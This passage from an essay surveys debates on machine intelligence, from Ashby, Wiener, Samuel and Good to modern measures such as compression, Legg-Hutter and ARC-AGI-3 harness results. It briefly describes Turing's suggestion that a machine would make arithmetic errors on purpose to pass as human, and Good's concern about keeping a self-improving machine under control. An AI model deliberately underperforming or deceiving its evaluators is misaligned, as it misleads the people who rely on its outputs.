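Ashby extended the idea beyond chess in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He argued that generating possible answers is easy and choosing among them is hard. For example, the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, there are 50¹³, or about 2⁷³, possible strings, so picking out the equation takes about 73 yes-or-no choices, or bits. Ashby calculated that if each left or right turn a molecule makes after a collision counts as one bit, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the sequence for this equation more than 100,000 times a second. But they produce false equations just as readily, and nothing in the process separates the true ones from the false. Ashby thought that people admire geniuses for their ability to reject the wrong ideas.

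How much work it takes to select an answer depends on what the available tests reveal. For example, a lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million combinations, so it takes 20 bits to single out one of them (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

| What a test reveals | Method | Most tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole combination is right | try combinations one by one | 1,000,000 |
| Whether one dial is right | set each dial separately | 60 |
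| Which half of the remaining combinations holds the answer | discard half each time | 20 |

Ashby's own, larger example was a problem with a thousand parts, each with a hundred possible settings. It has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far more than any machine could ever try. If each part can be tested separately, 100,000 tests are enough, which take a little over a day at one per second. He also pointed out that search is easier when small changes in a solution make small changes in its quality, because the searcher can then improve the solution step by step. Training predictive networks relies on this property. Ashby thought chess often lacks it, since moving a rook by one square can turn a good position into a lost one.

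Ashby argued that a designer could get more selection out of a machine than they put in. He gave the example of a man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone Green, which is a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. In the same way, a designer can make the small choice of a goal and a method of testing, and leave the machine to make the much larger choice of a solution. Ashby compared this to a stoker, who supplies little of a factory's power with his own muscles but keeps it running by shovelling coal, which supplies the rest.

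Ashby had already built a machine that worked on this principle, the homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle that was supposed to settle in the centre. Whenever the needles failed to settle, the machine switched to another of about 300,000 combinations of internal settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. It stopped switching when a combination kept all four needles stable. Ashby hadn't worked out in advance which combinations would do this. The homeostat shows that a machine can find a solution its designer didn't know, though only for a problem much simpler than the economic ones he hoped to solve.

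One can object that the secretary contributed no intelligence, because whoever compiled the directory had already matched the names with the numbers. Ashby later accepted the principle behind this objection, arguing in *What is an intelligent machine?* that people and machines can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. The result of a chess game that ends in a win or a loss provides at most one bit, so a machine needs at least 20 games to find the best of a million sets of criteria from results alone, and usually far more because luck affects the results. A machine can therefore outperform its designer if it receives information the designer lacks or makes better use of the information they share.

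### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

By 1960, people could argue about a real machine of this kind. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice. Simon Fraser University's course notes on AI describe it as one of the most successful early game-playing programs and say it reached club level by the 1960s.

Samuel's checkers program scored a position by multiplying each feature, such as the number of pieces or their mobility, by a weight and adding the results. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) explains how it learned the weights. The program scored the current position, then looked several moves ahead and scored the position that the best play on both sides would lead to. If the first score was +2 and the look-ahead gave −1, the first score was too high, and the program adjusted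 its weights to bring the two closer. It was learning to predict the result of its own longer calculation. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play, the program could play a better game than the person who wrote it. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features, but not the right weights.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used a checkers program as evidence against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that hasn't been put in. He argued that machines can and do overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. People who had played the program told him that its tactics showed originality, and he saw originality even in the way it weighted its strategy. He also noted that it was clumsy at finishing a won game because it used the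 same strategy with few pieces on the board as with many.

Wiener thought machines often surpassed people in tasks without surpassing them in intelligence, a narrower claim than his critics sometimes suggested. Machines could be faster and more precise than the brain but still inferior to it in what he called the higher areas of logic. A machine at the lowest level follows a fixed policy, and one at the next level improves its policy with experience. A machine at a still higher level would decide how much past experience is relevant, as a chess theorist does when he judges that an old style of play is worth reviving. Wiener saw no definite limit to the level machines could reach, but expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time.

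Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

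The two men had little to disagree about on playing strength, since Samuel himself had reported that the program could outplay him. His statement that nothing comes out that hasn't been put in is therefore false if it means that the programmer already had the knowledge in the final weights, though it is true in the weaker sense that the program and its inputs determined those weights. Samuel's program learned partly by playing another version of itself, and everything it learned from those games already followed from the rules of checkers and the program itself. But neither Samuel nor anyone else had worked out all those consequences, so Turing's reply to Lovelace also applies to Samuel's objection.

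Samuel was right that his checkers program had no aims of its own. It never chose to play checkers or decided that winning was good, and playing better didn't change that. Wiener therefore went too far when he inferred from its victories that it had escaped Samuel's fully effective control. Samuel could still stop the program or change its features at any time.

But some of Wiener's warnings apply even if machines have no will. He described a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because it keeps producing bottles that nobody buys. The factory's only intention is the one its owner gave it, as Samuel required. Wiener also thought that people might understand a fast machine's actions too late to correct them.

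Samuel's later writings suggest that neither man changed the other's mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's late fears as largely unjustified and as an almost paranoid obsession, but he also expected computers to enter many areas that Wiener had once thought closed to them. Samuel was more optimistic than Wiener about what machines could do, and denied only that greater ability would give them purposes of their own.

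### Kolmogorov and the argument from undecidable questions

Samuel considered it absurd to think of people as mechanical. Kolmogorov, who had worked on prediction before Wiener, saw nothing degrading in the idea that a person is a complex material system. He gave a public lecture called "Automata and Life" in 1961, and *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis, 1968) contains an account of it with a reply from an opponent.

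Kolmogorov defined thinking by what a system does, regardless of what it is made of. For example, one might agree that any material system thinks if people can discuss problems of modern science or literature with it intelligently. He saw no objection in principle to building a machine that thinks in this sense. He didn't require it to resemble a person, so it wouldn't need to pass Turing's imitation test, where a machine must be mistaken for a human in conversation.

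He was much more sceptical about the machines of his time, and made fun of claims that they could compose. He described a program that stores about 70 songs. It takes the last four notes it has written, finds the songs that contain the same sequence, picks one at random and copies the note that follows. It then repeats this with the latest four notes. If the program matches seven notes, it copies one song to the end, because hardly any two songs share a sequence that long. Matching only two produces noise, because so many notes can follow. This machine predicts the next note from the notes so far, much as a language model predicts the next token, but it can only look up sequences it has stored.

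Kolmogorov also answered an argument from mathematical logic. In any sufficiently rich formal system, mathematicians can pose meaningful questions that the system's rules can't settle. Some people concluded that machines can apply the rules, but only humans can find the right answers to such questions. Kolmogorov replied that this idealises people by assuming they can answer any question correctly and carry out calculations of any length. By that standard, he argued, it is easy to prove that people can't think either.

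In the same year, the Oxford philosopher John Lucas published the best-known version of the argument in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*. It uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any formal system F that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F proved G, G would be false, and it can be shown that F would then contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

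Lucas argued that a person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, while a machine that proves only what F proves can't prove G, so the person isn't that machine. Since the same construction works for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, he concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Turing had discussed the argument in 1950. University of St Andrews' *Refuting Lucas* quotes his reply that although every particular machine has limits, nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. He also doubted that outdoing one machine proves much, since there might be "other machines cleverer again" (quoted in Singularity Weblog's *Turing à la Nikolić*). The St Andrews lecture notes call this a decisive refutation, which is too strong. Lucas claimed only that for each machine there is something a person can do that it can't, not that a person could beat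 every machine at once. But Turing's second point does undermine any attempt to infer from Lucas's argument that humans are superior in general, since a person who can find one sentence a machine can't prove may still be worse than the machine at everything else.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam found a more serious problem in 1960. The reasoning above establishes only a conditional statement, "if F is consistent, then G is true", and F can prove that too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that F is consistent. This may be possible for a simple system, but nobody knows how to do it for one as complicated as a human mind. Lucas thought a person may reasonably take his own reasoning to be consistent, despite occasional mistakes. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that, at most, Lucas's argument shows that if a person is a machine, he can't find out which one. Because nobody knows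 how to establish the consistency it requires, Lucas's proof fails, although its failure doesn't prove that the mind is a machine.

Even a successful proof that the human mind isn't a machine would have little bearing on prediction. Forecasting rain or a pilot's course doesn't require proving a Gödel sentence, and such a mind could still have a worse Brier score than a machine.

Kolmogorov thought that finite limits matter more in practice. Suppose a device responds in one of two ways to each setting of three two-way switches. There are 8 settings and so 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for the device, and a person could write them all out. With five switches there are 32 settings and 2³², or more than four billion, rules. A machine can list more rules than a person can, but with a few more switches there are too many for a machine as well. He concluded that however far technology advances, machines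 will never solve problems that can be solved only by going through such huge numbers of cases. People face the same limit, so it gives them no advantage over machines.

### The Soviet debate about purpose

Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis, the editors of the collection, took a position closer to Samuel's. In their foreword, they argued that machines perform intellectual work only because people designed them for a specific purpose and put that purpose into their programs. They held that this was true even of machines that write their own programs, find shorter methods than the ones they were given, or build improved versions of themselves.

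The philosopher Ernest Kol'man developed the point in his reply to Kolmogorov, writing that a machine forms scientific hypotheses only because someone programmed it to. In support, he cited Kolmogorov's own encyclopedia article on cybernetics, which described even the most complex machines as performing auxiliary operations for purposes that people set. He also complained that a broad enough definition can prove anything, for example that dogs and chairs are the same because both have four legs.

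The complaint about definitions is partly right about Kolmogorov, because calling a machine a thinking being doesn't make it any more like a person. But the editors' position sets no limit on what machines can do. If a machine that designed a better version of itself could still count as doing only what people designed into it, so could a machine that outperformed people at every task. Their claim is about where a machine's purposes come from, and measuring a forecaster's accuracy doesn't require settling that.

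Soviet scientists had argued about performance more directly at a Moscow conference in June 1962, which about 1,000 specialists attended. According to a report by the CIA (1964), the neurophysiologist Pyotr Anokhin held that a machine can only solve problems that people assign, using methods that people give it. Viktor Glushkov, a leading figure in Ukrainian cybernetics, and the engineer A. A. Feldbaum replied that some machines already set themselves smaller problems while solving a large one. Glushkov thought a machine could be smarter than one person or even a group, but never smarter than human society as a whole, because people had created machines for their own use and not the reverse. This is a poor reason to expect a limit on ability, since people also built cranes for their own use, and a crane can lift more than its builders.

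Glushkov's use of society as the human standard is harder to dismiss. A designer works with mathematics, tools and parts that many other people developed, so a machine must surpass far more than one person's knowledge to be ahead of everything that went into it. *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (Kirtchik, 2023) explains that Soviet critics of thinking machines generally held that human thought itself is social, a product of the activity of many generations. Kirtchik writes that the view of the computer as a tool that assists human thinking eventually prevailed in Soviet AI. Germogen Pospelov, who led the effort to establish the field there, wrote in 1985 that a chess tournament between computers is really a tournament between their programmers.

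Pospelov's description works for two programs with fixed instructions, but it is harder to apply to Samuel's checkers program. Pospelov would have to say that Samuel beat himself when he lost to the program. It is simpler to say that Samuel was better at designing learning programs than at playing checkers.

Kirtchik also retells a 1961 story by the science fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov, in which 1,400 mathematicians sit in a stadium and pass zeros and ones to one another according to fixed rules. After several hours they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian without knowing it. The organiser concludes that machines can't think. Whatever the story shows about thinking, the group translated a sentence that its members couldn't have translated using their own understanding, so a lack of understanding in the parts doesn't limit the performance of the whole.

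### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Samuel's program became better than its designer at checkers, but not at writing checkers programs. The British statistician I. J. Good considered what would happen if a machine surpassed people at design as well.

Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought people could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby for many times the cost, and that a small further increase would reach the level of the baby Newton or better. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow. His figures were guesses, but the idea is reasonable. If the range of human ability is narrow compared with the gap between a lizard and a baby, there is no obvious reason for progress to stop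 at the level of the most able humans.

Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

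The definition is too weak to support Good's conclusion. It compares the machine with any single person, but large groups design machines. A machine that surpasses every member of a group may still be a worse designer than the group, though this gap may be small in practice, since many copies of the machine could work together. Even a machine that designs machines better than people do may not be able to design one better than itself.

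The conclusion also needs a premise about how the improvements continue. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of design ability, and each later improvement is r times the one before. If r is one half, the improvements are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20 points. If r is 0.9, the total never exceeds 100. Ability grows without limit in this model only if r is 1 or more. Even then, if r is exactly 1 and every new design takes two years, ability rises steadily by 5 points a year. An explosion also requires successive designs to bring larger gains or take less time.

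Good's definition doesn't specify how large the improvements are or how far apart they come. Ashby's limit gives one reason they might shrink or slow down. Each machine has to choose a better design from a very large number of possible ones, and for that it needs information about which designs work. A faster machine can calculate some of this information sooner, but some may require building a design and testing it.

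## Is better prediction the same as greater intelligence?

Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity. Wiener's predictor and Samuel's checkers program used past data to make better forecasts, which is a much narrower ability. Some researchers hold that intelligence is prediction, so they think the difference is only one of degree. Others measure intelligence by conversation, reward or speed of learning, and a machine can be ahead of people on one of these measures and behind on another.

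### Turing's test

In the imitation game that Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. The machine is meant to seem human, so anything it does much better than people can give it away. In Turing's sample conversation, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply, after about 30 seconds, is 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing explained that a machine playing the game well would make such mistakes on purpose.

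In the imitation game, a machine ties with a human if the judge can't tell them apart. If judges pick the machine as the human more than half the time, it is better than people at seeming human, but the game can't measure any other kind of superiority. For example, a machine that forecast world events better than anyone would have to hide that ability to pass as human.

### Prediction as compression

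The view that intelligence is prediction rests partly on a mathematical link between prediction and compression. Suppose a weather station reports sun, cloud, rain or snow each day in zeros and ones. With no forecast, it needs two bits per report. If a forecaster gives the four outcomes unequal probabilities, the station can use shorter codes for the more likely ones.

| Weather | Probability | Code | Bits |
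|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Rain | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

No code is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split 010110 into 0, 10 and 110, which mean sun, cloud and rain. If the probabilities match the true frequencies, the average report takes 1.75 bits. A better forecaster would change the probabilities every day based on earlier weather. The receiver can run the same forecaster on the same past reports, so it always knows which codes are in use.

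In general, an outcome with probability p needs −log₂ p bits, which is the forecaster's log loss measured in bits. This is usually not a whole number, but a method called arithmetic coding encodes a whole message at once and comes within two bits of the ideal total. A predictor's total log loss on a text is therefore almost exactly the size of the file it can compress the text into. Conversely, using a code of L bits for an outcome amounts to giving that outcome a probability of 2^(−L).

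The computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned this into a contest in 2006. The Hutter Prize pays people who compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia further than anyone before them, without losing a character. The size of the decompression program counts too, because otherwise a contestant could hide the text inside it. Hutter argues that a program can't compress such varied text very much with spelling and grammar alone, and that to compress it further, the program needs facts about the world and eventually has to follow an article's reasoning.

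Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, proposed in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that the neocortex constantly predicts what it is about to sense. If someone secretly moved your front doorknob by a few centimetres, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, even if you were thinking about something else. Hawkins took this as a sign that the brain had already predicted where the knob would be. He wanted to measure intelligence by the ability to remember and predict patterns, and he rejected Turing's focus on behaviour because a person can be intelligent while lying silently in the dark.

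According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published a similar measure, the perplexity of its base models over time, and suggested it as a way to track progress. A base model is a network that has had only its initial training in predicting text. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the model's average log loss in bits, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens each time.

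This measure has the weakness of counting every bit equally. Suppose a detective story has eight equally likely suspects. A reader who works out the murderer from the clues saves three bits when the detective gives the name. A program that learns that the author always writes "towards" instead of "toward" may save as much over three uses of the word. A lower log loss shows that a model has found more regularity, but not whether the regularity matters or took reasoning to find.

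### Reward across all computable environments

Hutter's other definition of intelligence, developed with Shane Legg, covers acting as well as predicting. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program). A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, though they look random. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to store it.

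No program can calculate the complexity of every object. If one could, a short program could use it to find the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print it. That short program would have produced a string that no short program can produce, which is a contradiction.

Legg and Hutter presented their definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted it to cover human intelligence without making people the standard. It gives an agent π the score

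Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent π is any rule that chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a program that returns an observation and a reward after each action. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

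Because of the weights, an agent that earns 0.9 in a 10-bit environment and 0.2 in a more complex 13-bit one gets about three times as much from the pair as an agent that earns 0.2 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

Good predictions help an agent in most of these environments, but the agent also has to choose actions that bring rewards. The measure grew out of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which combines Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor with a search for the best action. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no real computer can run it.

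The score also cannot be computed exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that it is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can get closer to the true value the longer it runs but never finishes. Their practical version uses a random sample of environments instead of summing over infinitely many.

The score also depends on which universal computer defines K. Translating programs from one computer to another adds at most a fixed length, which hardly matters for the complexity of a long object. But if the translation adds 20 bits to one environment's program and none to another's, the relative weights of the two environments change by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. The same two agents could therefore rank differently under two reasonable choices of computer.

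*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Surveys give a reason to be wary of this principle. If 40 percent of people don't reply, the simplest assumption is that they resemble those who did, but no one can tell from the replies whether this is true.

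### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence should not be measured by skill, which is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". With enough built-in knowledge or training data, he wrote, developers can produce high skill at almost any task in a system that can do little else. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill across some range of tasks, with more credit for tasks that differ more from those it has met before. By this definition, if two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000, the faster learner is more intelligent.

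This fits how people talk about children. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that adults tend to call children gifted for learning fast, not for being "walking encyclopedias". But *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning. A retired judge who learns new things slowly may still reason about the law better than a quick student. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) therefore measures what a system has already acquired separately from how efficiently it acquires more. Once a network's training ends, its learning efficiency is zero by that measure, but it keeps its intelligence.

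Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test his definition. In the first version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems scored below 20 percent on it for five years, until 2024. A harder version followed in March 2025. The third version, released in full in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. Its scoring compares how many actions people and machines need. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expected this to allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently they learn.

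In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described its new test as the only one of its kind that AI systems hadn't yet mastered. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model can remember between moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

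OpenAI had already complained about the official set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It described a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness kept the model's reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two models used different harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, though Strands Agents was promoting its own harness.

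| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's published result | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning turned off | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands (vendor's claim) | 99.95% |

The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike, but the adapter seems at least as fair for comparing a model with people, who also remember their earlier reasoning when they play a game. According to ARC Prize, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, so a machine is now ahead of the typical human on the test designed for Chollet's definition of intelligence.

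This is weaker than being ahead under the definition, which also takes past experience into account. Astra trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and counting its actions in a game leaves that training out. The test relies on its games being new enough that earlier training helps little. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns, it may also measure skill at one type of puzzle more than general intelligence. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, entered a program that doesn't learn. It maps the screens it has seen and systematically tries new actions. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in the preview version, so solving a level isn't in itself evidence of learning.

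### Predicting, explaining and intervening

Statisticians have long argued over whether good predictions show understanding. In 2001, Leo Breiman described two cultures in the field. One assumes a model of how nature produces the data, while the other treats that process as unknown and judges a method by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman favoured the second, but he noted that very different models often predict equally well. When they do, accuracy can't show which of them, if any, describes the real mechanism.

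In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), Galit Shmueli pointed out that a false model can predict better than a true one. Suppose a fertiliser raises a crop's yield by 1 unit, but the estimate of this effect from the available data has a standard error of 2. A model that ignores the fertiliser is wrong by 1 on each treated field, which adds 1² = 1 to its squared error. A model that includes the estimated effect adds 2² = 4 on average. The model that leaves out this real cause therefore gives better forecasts until there are enough data to bring the standard error below 1.

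The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between observing, intervening and imagining that things had gone otherwise. Suppose storms follow 80 percent of low barometer readings but occur on only 20 percent of days. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with a probability of 0.8. Someone who pushes the needle down without checking the air pressure should still put the probability at 0.2, because barometers don't cause storms. Pearl writes these probabilities as P(storm | low) and P(storm | do(low)). Records of readings and storms are enough to estimate the first, but estimating the second also requires some knowledge of causes.

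Even a perfect experiment can't always answer a question about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose half the patients who take a drug in a trial die, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have lived. The results would be the same, but a patient who took the drug and died would have survived without it only in the second case.

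Someone who equates intelligence with prediction can fairly reply that forecasting the result of an intervention is still forecasting. A language model's training text includes reports of many experiments, and its log loss falls if it predicts their results correctly. But this reply doesn't work for the patient who died, because nobody can observe what would have happened to him without the drug, so there is no outcome to score a prediction against.

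### The orbit experiment

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions without explaining why the orbits had that shape. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics.

A network with 109 million weights learned to predict planets' next positions from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. It represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 possible tokens. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

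To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it generalised from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, a system's state is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which together determine what happens next. The team invented 100 small tasks, each using a simple formula to turn the state into a number, and for each task they trained a separate copy of the network on 100 examples. If the network organised orbits by their state, its copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

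In a second, more direct test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law gives this force as G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they gave the true state to a very simple predictor, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search didn't cause the errors.

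A network can apparently predict the next move in the board game Othello well by keeping track of only part of the position. A network trained on game records almost always predicted a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained such a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often misplaced pieces, but its wrong boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the set-up of the orbit experiment for much of the failure. The 7,000 coordinate tokens started out as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn which values were close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use and checked how well a simple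 linear formula could recover certain quantities from its internal values. In the table, 1 means perfect recovery.

| Past positions available | Recovery of the ellipse's shape | Recovery of the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long memory, the network apparently fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, while with a short one it computed something like Newton's force. It predicted better with the long memory because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. As in Shmueli's argument, the model closer to the real mechanism, here the short-memory one, gave worse forecasts.

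This reply is limited because Liu and colleagues gave every sun in their simulations the same gravitational strength, so the network never had to work out a mass. Vafa and colleagues also object in general to this way of reading a network's internal values, since it can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Still, both teams agree on the main point that accurate prediction of orbits didn't by itself lead a network to Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that did recover the law, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

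According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a model that predicted correctly without encoding Newton's laws would be strong evidence that present AI models can't understand the world. But a small network trained only on orbits may be weak evidence about large general models. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that these were forces. Most of the answers were poor.

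In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro about 15,000 simulated observations of a sun and a planet and told it they came from a "nanocircuit". In 67 minutes it arrived at something like one circular orbit around another, but not at ellipses. Panchekha tried this only once and admits that he may have made the task too hard.

Newer models may do better. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This is evidence that a system first trained to predict text can form explicit models of something new. But companies also train such systems by rewarding them for solving problems, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone was enough.

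A forecaster can also be accurate without a coherent model of the world. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that language-model forecasters often give probabilities that can't all be right, such as a higher chance that a candidate wins by at least 5 percent than by at least 1 percent. They trained a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them. This removed more than 80 percent of the inconsistency, by their measures, and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. In this case, a more coherent picture of the world also gave better predictions, but the original forecaster scored fairly well without one.

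### One system under each definition

A system could forecast elections, prices and wars better than any person, yet need 10,000 rounds to learn a new card game that an ordinary adult picks up in 20. Whether it is more intelligent than that adult depends on the definition of intelligence.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's test | Behind, or level at best | It has to hide its forecasting skill and would give itself away if the judge taught it a new game. |
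| Prediction or compression | Ahead on familiar kinds of data | Its log loss is lower on world events but higher during the first rounds of a new game. |
| Legg and Hutter | Probably behind | Simple environments carry most of the weight, and it has to learn each one from scratch. |
| Chollet | Behind | It needs 500 times as much experience to reach the same skill. |

The result under Legg and Hutter's measure is the least certain, because nobody can compute the score and an ordinary adult might also do badly in many of the environments it includes. But the system's main strength would hardly count, because any program that simulates world politics would have to be very long, and its weight in the sum would therefore be close to zero.

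The system is clearly ahead of humans only if intelligence means prediction and the test data resemble what it already knows. Hutter and Hawkins could fairly object that a system this slow to learn a card game predicts card games poorly, and so isn't an excellent predictor in general. If a good predictor must also predict well in new situations from the first few observations, their definition is much closer to Chollet's. Accurate forecasts of elections and prices are then evidence of intelligence in those subjects, and a tester would need new tasks to find out whether that intelligence extends further.

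## Can a network trained to predict people become better than people?

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote. A network's loss in this training is lowest when its probabilities match how often people write each continuation, including the wrong ones. If 80 percent of writers make the same mistake in a sum, the network scores best by giving that mistake a probability of 80 percent. The network therefore seems unable to become better than people, since a perfect imitation of them would repeat all their mistakes.

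This reasoning confuses predicting what a person will write next with doing what the person was trying to do, such as adding numbers correctly or winning a game. Training scores the network only on its predictions.

### People against small networks at predicting text

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people and networks at guessing the next token of a text in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Sixty people played an online game in which they guessed each token of a random passage from a collection of web pages, seeing the right answer before guessing the next one. They made 18,530 guesses, with an average accuracy of 29 percent. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, got 56 percent on the same collection. GPT-Neo-125M, a network about 1,400 times smaller, did better than every player. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses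 each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 percent.

The players were at a disadvantage because they hadn't studied how the program splits words into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because splitting had confused people or because the filter removed many rare names, whose frequencies networks estimate unusually well.

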